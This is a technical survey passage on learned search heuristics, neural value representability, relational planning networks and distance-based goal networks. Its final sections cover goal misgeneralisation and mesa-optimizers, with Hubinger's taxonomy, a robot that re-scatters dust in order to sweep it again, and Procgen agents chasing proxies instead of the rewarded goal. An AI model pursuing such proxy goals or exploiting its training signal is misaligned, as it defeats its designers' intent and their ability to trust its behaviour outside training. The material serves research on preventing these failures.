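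Chrestien and colleagues state exactly when a search makes no such mistakes. They call a heuristic a perfect ranking if there is an optimal path such that, at every stage, the next state on it scores strictly better than every other state on the search's list. They prove that a search explores only states on the optimal path it returns if and only if its heuristic is a perfect ranking. They describe the theorem as trivial, since it adds little to the fact that the search always takes the best-scoring state, but it shows that the only comparisons that matter are between states on the path and states off it. The search never has to choose between two states on the path, so scores can rise as well as fall along it.

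In one example, an agent has to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only left or down. The true distance to the goal falls from 8 to 0 along the path. After training on a single solution, the learned ratings, where lower is better, fall from 0 to −191.5 at the turn in the path and then jump back to 0. An agent that only made moves that improved the rating would stop at the turn, but the search reaches the goal without a detour because every alternative on its list has a worse rating.

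The search in that example is A\*, which adds the cost so far to the estimated remaining distance. Increasing transformations of the estimate can harm this search, because rescaling the estimate changes its weight relative to the cost so far. A\* can also be inefficient when the distances are exact. On the grid with the wall, all 22 squares on shortest paths score 8, so if A\* breaks ties in favour of the squares nearest the start, it explores 21 squares before it reaches the goal.

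A\* guarantees a shortest path if the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining distance. The grid distance is admissible because a wall can only lengthen a path. A search can therefore use it to find an optimal plan, but a greedy agent that follows it may not reach the goal at all. Learned estimates usually aren't guaranteed to be admissible. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) calls learning admissible heuristics an open problem and instead trains a network to combine heuristics that are already admissible.

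### Training a network to rank

If the order of states is what matters, a network could learn that order directly. Chrestien and colleagues compared this approach with learning distances on eight kinds of puzzle, using the same networks. One training loss was the squared error in the estimated distance along solved paths. The other, a ranking loss, penalised the network whenever it scored a state on the path worse than an alternative that would have been on the search's list. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, at the largest size for puzzles tested at several sizes. For each search, it shows the ranking loss designed for that search.

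| Test problems | A\*, ranking | A\*, distance | Greedy search, ranking | Greedy search, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 98 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| N-Puzzle | 89 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Spanner | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevators | 91 | 36 | 85 | 76 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 55 | 42 | 49 | 43 |
| Maze with teleports, 60 × 60 | 49 | 32 | 48 | 34 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 39 | 32 | 36 | 32 |

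The paper describes ranking as always better, but with greedy search it only ties in four of the eight cases. The ranking networks' training data also included wrong turns one step off the solved path, which the other networks' data did not. A network trained only on distances along the path can have zero training error and still rate a wrong turn as closer to the goal than any state on the path.

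Another ranking loss, which used only states on the path, helps to separate the two effects. With this loss, A\* solved 75% of the Elevators problems but only 35% of the large mazes, close to the 32% for distance training. Much of the advantage on the mazes may therefore come from training on wrong turns. The comparison is imperfect because this loss ranks states on the path against one another, which the search never has to do.

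Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, found that networks with accurate value estimates could still produce poor plans. They trained networks on examples from an optimal planner to predict the length of the best plan starting with a given action. Across three network designs, the average error on the planner's own actions was between 0.5 and 2.2 steps. But the examples contained no values for actions the planner didn't take, and the networks often gave every action the same value, so the agents chose more or less at random. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, they handled problems only up to size 5, while networks that rated states instead of actions reached sizes of 14 to 52.

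The remedy was a penalty whenever the value of an action the planner did not choose fell below the true remaining distance plus 1. This deliberately makes some values too high. At the start of the grid, up, down and right all lead to the goal in 8 moves. If the planner went up, the penalty pushes the values for down and right to at least 9. These errors do not make the agent's plan worse, because it needs only one good move.

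With the penalty, the best of the three designs handled Blocksworld problems up to size 54 or 55. On seven sets of competition problems, it solved about 58% to 60% on average, compared with 27% for the same design when it rated states and 55% for LAMA-first, a conventional planner that does not learn.

### Right in training, wrong elsewhere

A ranking can be perfect on every training problem and still fail on a new one, as the grid distance does when a wall is added to an open grid. Chrestien and colleagues trained their Sokoban networks on puzzles with three boxes. With A\*, the ranking network solved 99% of new three-box puzzles but only 55% of seven-box puzzles.

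On problems larger than those used in training, learned values may rank neighbouring moves more reliably than distant states. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained relational networks on small problems, with at most 29 objects in Blocksworld, and tested them on problems with up to 488. An agent that greedily picked each move using the learned action values solved every Blocksworld test, while a weighted form of A\* guided by the same values solved 79%. On Spanner, the greedy agent solved 100% and the search solved 27%.

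The paper gives two reasons. The largest problems have huge numbers of actions (one has 46.7 million in its first state), so the search reaches its limit of 10,000 explored states or one hour. The network also scores all the actions in one state together, which helps it rank them but does not make scores from different states comparable. The greedy agent only needs to compare actions within a state, while the search also needs to compare them across states. The experiment does not show how much each reason contributes.

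The search did better than the greedy agent on Sokoban, solving 32% of the puzzles against 14%. A wrong push there can make the puzzle unsolvable, but a search can return to an earlier position. A second heuristic can also help a search recover when a learned value leads it away from the goal. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) describes a planner that keeps two lists of states, one ordered by a learned value and the other by a conventional heuristic, and takes states from them in turn.

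Moving to a new kind of puzzle is harder still. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) argue that one value function for many kinds of puzzle would need a common scale of distance, which doesn't exist, whereas ranking the available actions doesn't need one. Their network takes the puzzle's rules as input and describes each action by what it requires and what it makes possible, not by its name. They trained it on seven kinds of puzzle at a time and tested it on the eighth.

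The network solved 58.3% of the test problems from the kinds it had trained on. On unseen kinds it solved 22.6%, compared with 3.3% for random moves. Its success rate on most of the unseen kinds was between 4% and 29%, with 68% on one. It had particular difficulty where actions have the same structure but different roles, such as moving a truck and flying an aeroplane. These experiments compare ways of describing a puzzle to the network, and every version ranks actions, so they do not test whether ranking transfers better than values.

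## Which value proxies a small network can represent

A greedy agent needs its ratings to be in the right order, but they don't have to be exact. A small network may still be unable to represent any function that gives that order. For the grid with the wall, we can check whether it can by writing out the weights.

### Four units for the wrong distance, seven for the right one

The grid distance from column x, row y to the goal at (6,3) is |x − 6| + |y − 3|. Two ReLU units make an absolute value, because one outputs the size of a positive number and the other the size of a negative one. Four units therefore compute the whole proxy:

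ReLU(x − 6) + ReLU(6 − x) + ReLU(y − 3) + ReLU(3 − y)

At the start, (2,3), they output 0, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 4.

Each of these units takes only the column or only the row as input. The output therefore has the form g(x) + k(y), where x is the column and y is the row, no matter how many such units the designer adds. No rating of this form produces a greedy plan that reaches the goal from the start.

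To prove this, suppose that lower ratings are better, that the agent moves only to better-rated squares, and that it passes the wall through the upper opening. To the left of the wall, it must step from row 3 to row 2. The column stays the same, so g(x) does not change, and the step is an improvement only if k(2) < k(3). To the right, it must step back from row 2 to row 3, which is an improvement only if k(3) < k(2), a contradiction. The same argument works for the lower opening, with row 4 in place of row 2.

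An agent that takes the best available move even when it makes the rating worse also fails, unless ties happen to break in its favor. In row 1 it can always stay put by pushing against the edge, so it steps down only if k(2) is no higher than k(1). But it can reach row 1 and then move along it only if k(1) is no higher than k(2), so the two values must be equal.

A strictly increasing function preserves the order of the ratings, so the proof also rules out the straight-line distance, √((x − 6)² + (y − 3)²). It also rules out any product of a positive function of the column and a positive function of the row, because the logarithm of such a product is a sum.

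A correct rating needs at least one unit that responds to the column and row together. Add a fifth unit, ReLU(x − 3), to the first layer, and feed the five outputs into a second layer with two units:

p = ReLU(sum of the first four outputs)

q = ReLU(4 − 2|y − 3| − 4·ReLU(x − 3))

Here |y − 3| is the sum of the two row units. The distance to the goal is p + q, where p is the grid distance and q is the extra distance the wall adds. The wall adds 4 moves in row 3, and 2 fewer for each row closer to an opening. From column 4 onwards, the last term subtracts at least 4, so q is 0.

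| Square | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3), the start | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (3,3), behind the wall | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| (3,2) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (3,1), beside the opening | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (5,3), past the wall | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is correct on all 32 open squares. A taller wall would need the same number of units. If it extended m rows above and below row 3, with an opening beyond each end, the designer would only have to replace both 4s in q with 2(m + 1). Several irregularly shaped walls would usually need more units, because each adds its own correction.

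These weights encode one particular wall. If someone removes the wall, the agent still reaches the goal, but it may take 8 moves from the start instead of 4, depending on how it breaks ties.

Neither network is the smallest possible. On a grid of this size, three units are enough for the grid distance, because that distance equals ReLU(y − x + 6) + 2·ReLU(x − 6) + 2·ReLU(3 − y) − 3. A single hidden layer can also represent the real distance if its units receive both coordinates. The number x + 7(y − 1) is different for every square, so a function made of 31 straight pieces can take that number as input and match any 32 ratings. This takes 31 units and amounts to a lookup table, whereas the seven-unit network uses the shape of the wall.

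### When the values need exponentially many pieces

On a grid, a lookup table never needs more pieces than there are squares. With a continuous state there is no such limit. Dong and colleagues constructed their task on a line to show how far the number of pieces can grow. The state is a number s from 0 up to 1, and there are two actions:

f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1

f(s, 1) = (2s + 2⁻ᴴ) mod 1

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the state s is at least ½, minus a small penalty if it chooses action 1. For either action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the present state, with at most three pieces.

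Doubling s shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the leading digit. Action 1 also adds 1 to the H-th digit of the next state, which becomes the leading digit H − 1 moves later. The agent should therefore use action 1 when that digit would otherwise be 0.

When γ = 0.75, H is 4. At s = 0.375, or 0.01100 in binary, action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 leads to 0.1101. The extra 1 earns a reward later, so action 1 is optimal. At s = 0.40625, or 0.01101 in binary, action 0 leads to 0.1101, and action 1 would turn the last digit into a 0, so action 0 is optimal. The optimal action switches every 1/32 of the line, so the optimal policy has 32 pieces.

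In general it has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 at γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. The optimal value function is a fractal, with no straight pieces.

Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that collects only 92% of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces in H, if it is made of linear pieces. A value estimate also needs exponentially many pieces for its greedy policy to reach 92%. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot represent either one if its number of units grows only polynomially with H.

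A simple policy can still do moderately well. An agent that always chooses action 0 collects about 73% of the best possible total when H is large, according to the paper's formula for the optimal value. Half the digits are 1 anyway, and no agent can change the digits that determine the first H rewards.

Adding layers can produce the same number of pieces with far fewer units than widening a single layer. Two units can compute 2·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as s goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into another copy of this layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers, with 20 units in all, make 1,024 pieces, while a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units. Dong and colleagues note that a deep network could represent the values of their task by repeating the calculation that links each value to the next, but they found such networks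 hard to train even on a toy problem.

Lookahead also reduces the number of pieces the network has to represent. With k steps of lookahead, a value function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for optimal play, because each simulated doubling moves the decisive digit one place to the left, where the pieces are twice as wide. At H = 10, five steps of lookahead reduce the number of pieces from 2,048 to 64, but an agent that tries every five-step sequence has to check 32 sequences per move.

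### Too few pieces, or not enough training?

Dong and colleagues designed that task to be difficult, so they also generated tasks at random, with a horizon of 10 steps and at most four pieces in the rule for each action. Of 1,000 fully random tasks, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. When they generated rules that fluctuated more, 68.7% of the tasks had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces.

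One task has an optimal policy with 765 pieces and optimal action values with about 40,000. DQN trained on this task did not learn a nearly optimal policy, even with 16,384 units in its hidden layer and a million attempts. Adding three steps of lookahead to its learned values made the agent nearly optimal.

They take DQN's failure as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the network can represent. The piece counts support a weaker conclusion. A hidden layer of 16,384 units can make at most 16,385 pieces, which is too few to represent the exact values. But the agent only has to know which of two actions is better. For a policy with 765 pieces, the better action changes 764 times along the line, and about 765 units can produce that many changes. The network was therefore large enough to rate the actions in the right order, but DQN, which trains a network to match values, did not find such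 ratings.

*Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) also points to training. On an adapted version of the toy task, a network with four layers of 400 units fell well short of the optimal values. To check whether Q-learning was to blame, the researchers trained the same network directly on the correct values. They attribute the poor fit to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

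Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks whose best values a large network cannot represent, and found none. The tasks they tried included controlling a simulated humanoid, turning a cube with a robot hand and moving objects with a robot arm. With enough data, ordinary networks reached the best known performance on all of them. Lookahead did not improve that performance further, but it did help the agents learn from less data.

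### Are values harder to represent than rules?

The toy task has simple rules but complicated values. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) looked for the same contrast in more general tasks. In their simplest example, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and only the all-zero row gives a reward. The agent can reach that row only if the number of 1s is even, so the value function has to distinguish odd counts from even ones.

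They measure complexity by the size of a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. The number of gates such a circuit needs grows polynomially with n to compute the rules, but exponentially to compute the value. They prove the same kind of gap for a broader family of tasks.

This example does not carry over to ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit can add up its inputs. If c is the number of 1s, a single hidden layer of n units can compute

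ReLU(c) − 2·ReLU(c − 1) + 2·ReLU(c − 2) − 2·ReLU(c − 3) + …

which is 1 when c is odd and 0 when it is even. A function can therefore be very hard for one type of circuit and easy for a small network.

Their measurements bear more directly on networks. They used five standard simulated control tasks, including a four-legged robot, a hopping leg and a pole on a moving cart. For each task, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to predict the next state, the reward or the optimal value of an action. They divided each squared error by the average squared size of the target to make the errors comparable. In all five tasks, the error was much larger for the value than for the next state or the reward.

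The exact optimal values of these tasks are unknown, so Zhu and colleagues used another trained network's estimates as targets. The errors reflect any failure of training as well as a shortage of units. A larger error in the values does not necessarily lead to worse choices.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the policy to the comparison and identifies a potential hierarchy in which the rules are simplest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the optimal value function. The order can vary by task. Dong and colleagues point out that the rules can be more complicated than the values if much of the state has no effect on the reward. For a robot that only has to reach its charging station, the rules include how the curtains move, even though the value doesn't depend on it.

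A trained network made the same error in a maze as the four-unit network on the grid. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), agents learned to reach goals using value networks of different depths. The 4-layer network seemed to use straight-line distance to the goal as a proxy for value, and it gave high values to positions near the start even though a wall blocked the direct path. The 64-layer network gave high values near the goal, and these fell gradually with distance along the route through the maze.

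A further test separated the effects of the network and the data. When a deep agent collected the data, a deep learner did substantially better than a shallow one in all three environments. But when the data covered the environment poorly, both did similarly badly, because even a deep network cannot learn about a detour that is missing from its data.

### Puzzles with any number of objects

The seven-unit network takes two numbers as input and has its wall built into the weights. A relational network instead applies the same weights to every object and every fact about the objects, however many there are. What it can represent depends on how much the calculation has to grow as the puzzle gets larger.

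Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, measure this growth by depth and breadth. Depth is the number of layers, and breadth is the largest number of objects for which the network stores a joint vector. A network of breadth 2 stores a vector for every pair of objects.

The analysis works backwards from the goal. In Blocks World, suppose the goal is to clear block B, which has block A on top of it. The last action must lift A off B, which requires A to have nothing on it and the robot's hand to be empty. These two conditions become the next goals, and the planner tries to achieve them one after the other.

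Achieving one condition can undo another. If the robot has just lifted a block off A, putting it back would empty the robot's hand but cover A again, so the robot has to keep A clear while it empties its hand. The regression width is the largest number of such conditions the planner must protect at once, and it is 1 in Blocks World. The definition also requires that the planner can achieve the conditions in some fixed order and still find the shortest plan.

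If a puzzle has regression width k and no fact involves more than β objects, a relational network of breadth (k + 1)β can find the shortest plan, using a number of layers proportional to the plan's length. In Blocks World this breadth is 4, which for 50 blocks means about 6 million groups. If a simple rule can choose the next subgoal, as in Blocks World, the network does not have to track all the alternatives. Its breadth can then be as low as β, provided the rule itself needs no more.

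For goals that consist of a single fact, Mao and colleagues sort puzzles into three classes:

| Breadth | Depth | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Gripper |
| Fixed | Grows with the number of objects | Blocks World, Logistics, Rover, Elevator |
| Grows with the number of objects | Grows with the number of objects | Sokoban |

A network for Gripper needs only a fixed depth because the robot can move directly between any two rooms. In Blocks World, the network has to follow the stack upward to find the block to move first, so taller stacks require more layers. The hand-coded flooding networks for mazes also need more steps for longer paths.

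In Sokoban, several boxes may block the way to a target, and no simple rule gives the order in which to push them. Mao and colleagues say that a network of fixed size "likely cannot" solve Sokoban in general. Their theorems prove only that certain sizes are enough, so they do not rule out a smaller network for any of these puzzles.

The input can also change the depth a network needs. If the state already records whether one block is anywhere above another, the network can find the top of the stack containing block B in one step, by finding a block that is above B and has nothing on it.

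Mao and colleagues trained networks of breadth 2 on puzzles with up to about 10 objects and tested them on larger ones. In their matching task, an agent has to choose an object of type A that matches one of type B, which matches one of type C. The network has to look two matches ahead to make the first choice correctly. In their Logistics task, the agent has to find a route for a truck along one-way roads between cities. The table gives success rates for these two tasks. For Blocks World, the table gives the average number of moves, because every network succeeded every time.

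| Task and network | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 1 layer | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Matching, 2 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, 3 layers | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, more layers for more cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, 3 layers | 2.9 moves | 10.2 moves | 15.7 moves |
| Blocks World, more layers for more blocks | 2.5 moves | 3.1 moves | 3.5 moves |

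Both Logistics networks have three layers on maps of 10 cities, so they score the same on small maps. On a map of 50 cities, the growing network applies its layer 11 times. A perfect score at the training size therefore did not show whether the network could handle larger maps.

In Blocks World, the 3-layer network succeeded because an agent can eventually clear any block by putting blocks on the table at random. The network was too shallow, but this is visible only in the number of moves it took. Mao and colleagues chose by hand how fast the number of layers should grow, and a designer who does not know the length of the longest route would have to guess.

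### Facts that a relational network cannot combine

There are limits besides depth and breadth. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) tested relational networks on grids with blocked squares, similar to the one with the wall. It described each grid by its columns and rows instead of its squares. In this description, the grid with the wall has 12 objects (seven columns and five rows) and facts such as "column 4 and row 2 are blocked".

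A plain relational network keeps one vector for each object, and two objects exchange messages only if they appear in the same fact. To find the length of a path, the network has to pass information from a square to its neighbour, for example from column 3, row 3 to column 3, row 2. This step involves three objects, a column and two rows, but no fact in the description contains all three. According to Ståhlberg and colleagues, the plain network can therefore compute only "Manhattan distances". The network has the wall in its input but cannot combine that information correctly.

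They tried two changes. The first keeps a vector for every pair of objects. The second also adds facts that link three pairs, so that information about column 3 and row 3 can reach column 3 and row 2. They trained all the networks on 105 grids of fewer than 30 squares and tested them on grids of up to 32, always with a greedy agent:

| Network | Test grids solved |
|---|---|
| Plain relational network | 59.7% |
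| With pairs | 80.6% |
| With pairs and linking facts | 100% |
| Edge Transformer | 4.2% |

The plain network succeeded when the grid distance happened to be a good guide. The Edge Transformer, an existing design that also combines pairs of objects, did far worse, even though it can in theory represent at least as much as a network that only stores pairs. Being able to represent the right values was not enough for it to learn them.

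Other puzzles had a similar trade-off. Adding pairs and linking facts raised success on a larger version of Logistics from 50% to 100%, but lowered it on Gripper from 100% to 61%. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the drop to the large number of messages, which slowed training. In a task with several cleaning robots that can use different routes, both networks always succeeded, but the plain one averaged 215 moves and the larger one averaged 9.

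On grids, the designer can avoid the problem by treating each square as an object and recording which squares are adjacent. A plain network can then pass information directly between neighbouring squares and learn to guide an agent around obstacles.

*Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) gives an even smaller task whose value function the plain network cannot represent. The task has two objects, a and b, and one relation, q. Each action makes q true for an ordered pair the agent chooses, and the goal is for both q(a,b) and q(b,a) to be true. In one state, q(a,a) and q(b,b) are true, so the agent needs two actions. In the other, q(a,b) and q(b,a) are already true, so it needs none.

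The network gives both states the same value. It starts with identical vectors for a and b. In both states, each object appears once in the first position of q and once in the second, and the goal is also symmetric in a and b. All the messages are therefore identical, and the two vectors remain equal after any number of layers. The network cannot detect whether an object's partner in the current state is also its partner in the goal.

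Chen checked this with 100,000 random settings of the weights, and the two outputs never differed by more than 1%. He also trained the network on just these two states, with target values of 2 and 0. The average error never fell below 1, the lowest possible error for a network that gives both states the same value.

A different encoding can fix this, but more layers or wider vectors cannot. A network that keeps a vector for the pair (a,b) can distinguish the two states, because that pair appears in a q fact in only one of them. Chen recommends an older graph encoding in which a link between two objects carries all the relations that hold between them, including those in the goal.

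A plain relational network fails when two states differ only in how the objects are paired and it has no other way to tell the objects apart. It can still do well on other puzzles. In tests by Ståhlberg and colleagues, the plain network solved all 39 Blocks World problems.

### Networks built as distances

Some agents have to reach many goals, so their network takes a state and a goal and estimates the distance between them. The designer can build facts about distances into the network so that it does not have to learn them from data.

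One such fact is the triangle inequality. If d(x, z) is the smallest number of moves from x to z, then

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

because going through y is one way to get from x to z. Symmetry, d(x, y) = d(y, x), does not have to hold. Suppose that the upper opening in the grid allows movement only to the right. The trip from (3,1) to (5,1) still takes 2 moves, but the way back leads through the lower opening and takes 10. A network that always gives both directions the same distance can do no better than 6 for each, if it minimises the squared error.

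Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add a symmetric part and a one-way part:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max over i of ReLU(hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y))

Here φ and h are trained networks. The first term is the straight-line distance between two vectors. For the one-way opening, this distance could be 2. One of the functions hᵢ could then be 8 higher at (5,1) than at (3,1), which would add 8 to the distance back and nothing to the distance there.

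Both terms obey the triangle inequality for any weights. The one-way term does so because ReLU(a + b) is never more than ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). Liu and colleagues also prove that, with enough functions hᵢ, the formula can approximate any continuous distance of this kind on a bounded space.

Suppose a grid has one function hᵢ for each square i, with hᵢ(x) equal to the true distance from x to i. The function for square y then gives exactly d(x, y), and by the triangle inequality no other function gives more. The grid with the wall therefore needs at most 32 functions.

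The one-way term is useful even if every move is reversible, because straight-line distances between vectors can't exactly match path lengths on a grid. For example, a square may have open squares on its left, on its right and above it. Each of the three is one move from the middle square and two moves from the other two. In ordinary space, a point at distance 1 from two points that are 2 apart must lie halfway between them. The middle square's vector would therefore have to be halfway between the vectors for the left and right squares, and also halfway between those for the left and upper squares. The right and upper squares would then have the same vector, although they are two moves apart. Larger vectors or a larger network φ would not make an exact match possible, but an approximation may still be good enough for a greedy plan.

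In a toy test, Liu and colleagues trained networks on only 20 examples of the shortest distance between two points in a square. In part of the square, the agent could not move down. The symmetric term alone fitted these distances poorly, while the full formula became more accurate as the region with free movement grew. On 12 standard goal-reaching benchmarks, agents with the full formula needed less experience to learn than agents with other network designs.

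Imposing the triangle inequality reduces the number of functions the network can learn, but it does not rule out a bad proxy, because the grid distance also satisfies it. The network still has to learn about the wall from the data.

A designer can also change the space in which the network measures distance. In hyperbolic space, the volume within a given distance of a point grows exponentially with that distance, which suits branching routes. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) replaces the straight-line (Euclidean) distance in the deep maze agents' training method with hyperbolic distance. On hard navigation tasks, hyperbolic agents with 64 layers outperformed Euclidean agents with 1,024, trained more than 12 times as fast and used about a thirteenth as many weights. In difficult mazes for a simulated humanoid, the hyperbolic agents followed the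 corridors, while the Euclidean agents tried to go straight over the walls.

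## When training leaves the network with a different goal

A network can learn a different goal from the one its designer intended, even when the reward is correct and the network is large enough. Suppose an agent trains on the grid with the wall, earns 1 for reaching the goal, and receives the goal's position as an input. If the goal is at (6,3) in every attempt, the agent can earn the full reward by ignoring that input and always going to (6,3). When the designer later moves the goal to (7,5), in the bottom right corner, an agent that has learned to do this still takes a shortest path around the wall to (6,3) and stays there.

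*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it *goal-environment ambiguity* when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. For example, a network trained only on correct labels could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues the wrong one of these goals. It differs from the reward failures described earlier, such as the boat that circled in the lagoon and scored very well on its training reward. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised does badly even by its training reward, because it no longer pursues what it was rewarded for.

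### How a wrong aim can pass training

Hubinger and colleagues classified the ways a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for good plans, can do well in training despite having the wrong objective.

In *approximate alignment*, the network can represent only an approximation of the objective. Suppose a network searches over short plans and should rate them by the real distance to the goal, but is large enough to represent only the four-unit grid distance. It will pick plans that end at (3,3). A larger network is less likely to fail this way, but Hubinger and colleagues suspect that training it is also more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer.

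In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the learned goal happens to produce the intended result. A cleaning robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, which keeps the floors clean during training. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do that so it can sweep again.

In *instrumental alignment*, the reverse case, the intended result is a means to the learned goal. A robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust. If it can get dust faster by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant, it will do that instead.

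*Risks from Learned Optimization* also describes *suboptimality alignment*, in which a system with the wrong goal behaves well because of a mistake. A cleaning robot might aim to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly model the dirt it removes as destroyed. It cleans well until its model is corrected.

Training selects a network by its outputs, which makes it hard to separate the intended goal from a proxy that produces the same behaviour. Suppose a network is rewarded for light from a lamp, and pressing a button, which takes ten seconds to work, is the only way to turn the lamp on. A network that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. The training data show that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives ten seconds after the press, when the light comes on. But both networks earn the same reward, so training does not favour either.

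There are also reasons to expect training to favor a proxy over the intended goal. Pursuing a proxy can take less computation. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without further reasoning, whereas one who cared only about having descendants would first have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Also, more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones will probably be simpler. These arguments are plausible but informal, and they don't show how often the problem should appear in practice.

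### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations with deep networks. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of video games in which a program generates each level at random. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and typically trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Each test changed one thing about the game:

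| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually without the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
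| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches the intended goal. The agent was just as good at getting past enemies and obstacles when the coin had moved, but it then ran past the coin. It didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

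Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The failure with the cheese was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner is still nearly right when the cheese is a few squares away, whereas running to the end of a level is plainly wrong when the coin is in the middle.

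In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, not for the intermediate step of collecting keys. Each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, finding them is nearly all the work, so an agent that collects keys and opens the chests it comes across does well. In the test levels, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, which are only a display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal, because keys are a means to opening chests. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, it is closer to side-effect alignment, because the agent opens chests as a result of pursuing keys.

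This can happen only if the training levels vary enough for the agent to learn a real skill and a proxy correlates with the reward in training but not in the test. With too little variety, the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail on any new level. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn such a proxy when the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback, as keys do.

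### How many revealing levels does training need?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the repair is often harder than the 2% result suggests. They built three small grid worlds: one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels on which the proxy and the goal call for different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training went wrong on the corner and key tasks until that share reached around 10%, and on the dish task until it reached about 1%.

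The grid with the wall shows why a small share may not be enough. Let the goal be at (6,3) in 99% of attempts and at (7,5) in the other 1%, with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9. From the start, the two goals are 8 and 7 moves away, so a perfect agent averages

0.99 × 0.9⁷ + 0.01 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.479

An agent that always goes to (6,3) averages 0.474. The difference is about 1% of the reward, so training that stops slightly short of perfect can easily fail to correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the share of revealing levels does not exceed the shortfall that training tolerates, then some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the network and the algorithm.

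To fix this, they choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. For the agent that always goes to (6,3), regret is 0 when the goal is there and 0.53 when the goal is at (7,5). A program that selects high-regret levels will therefore keep giving it levels with the goal at (7,5) until it learns to go there. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the agent can lose at most ε on any mixture of the available levels.

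In experiments, every regret-based method tested learned the corner task when 1% of training levels were revealing. The best method also edited high-regret levels to make similar ones, and used a graph algorithm to calculate the highest possible return on each level. It worked in all three tasks even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was revealing.

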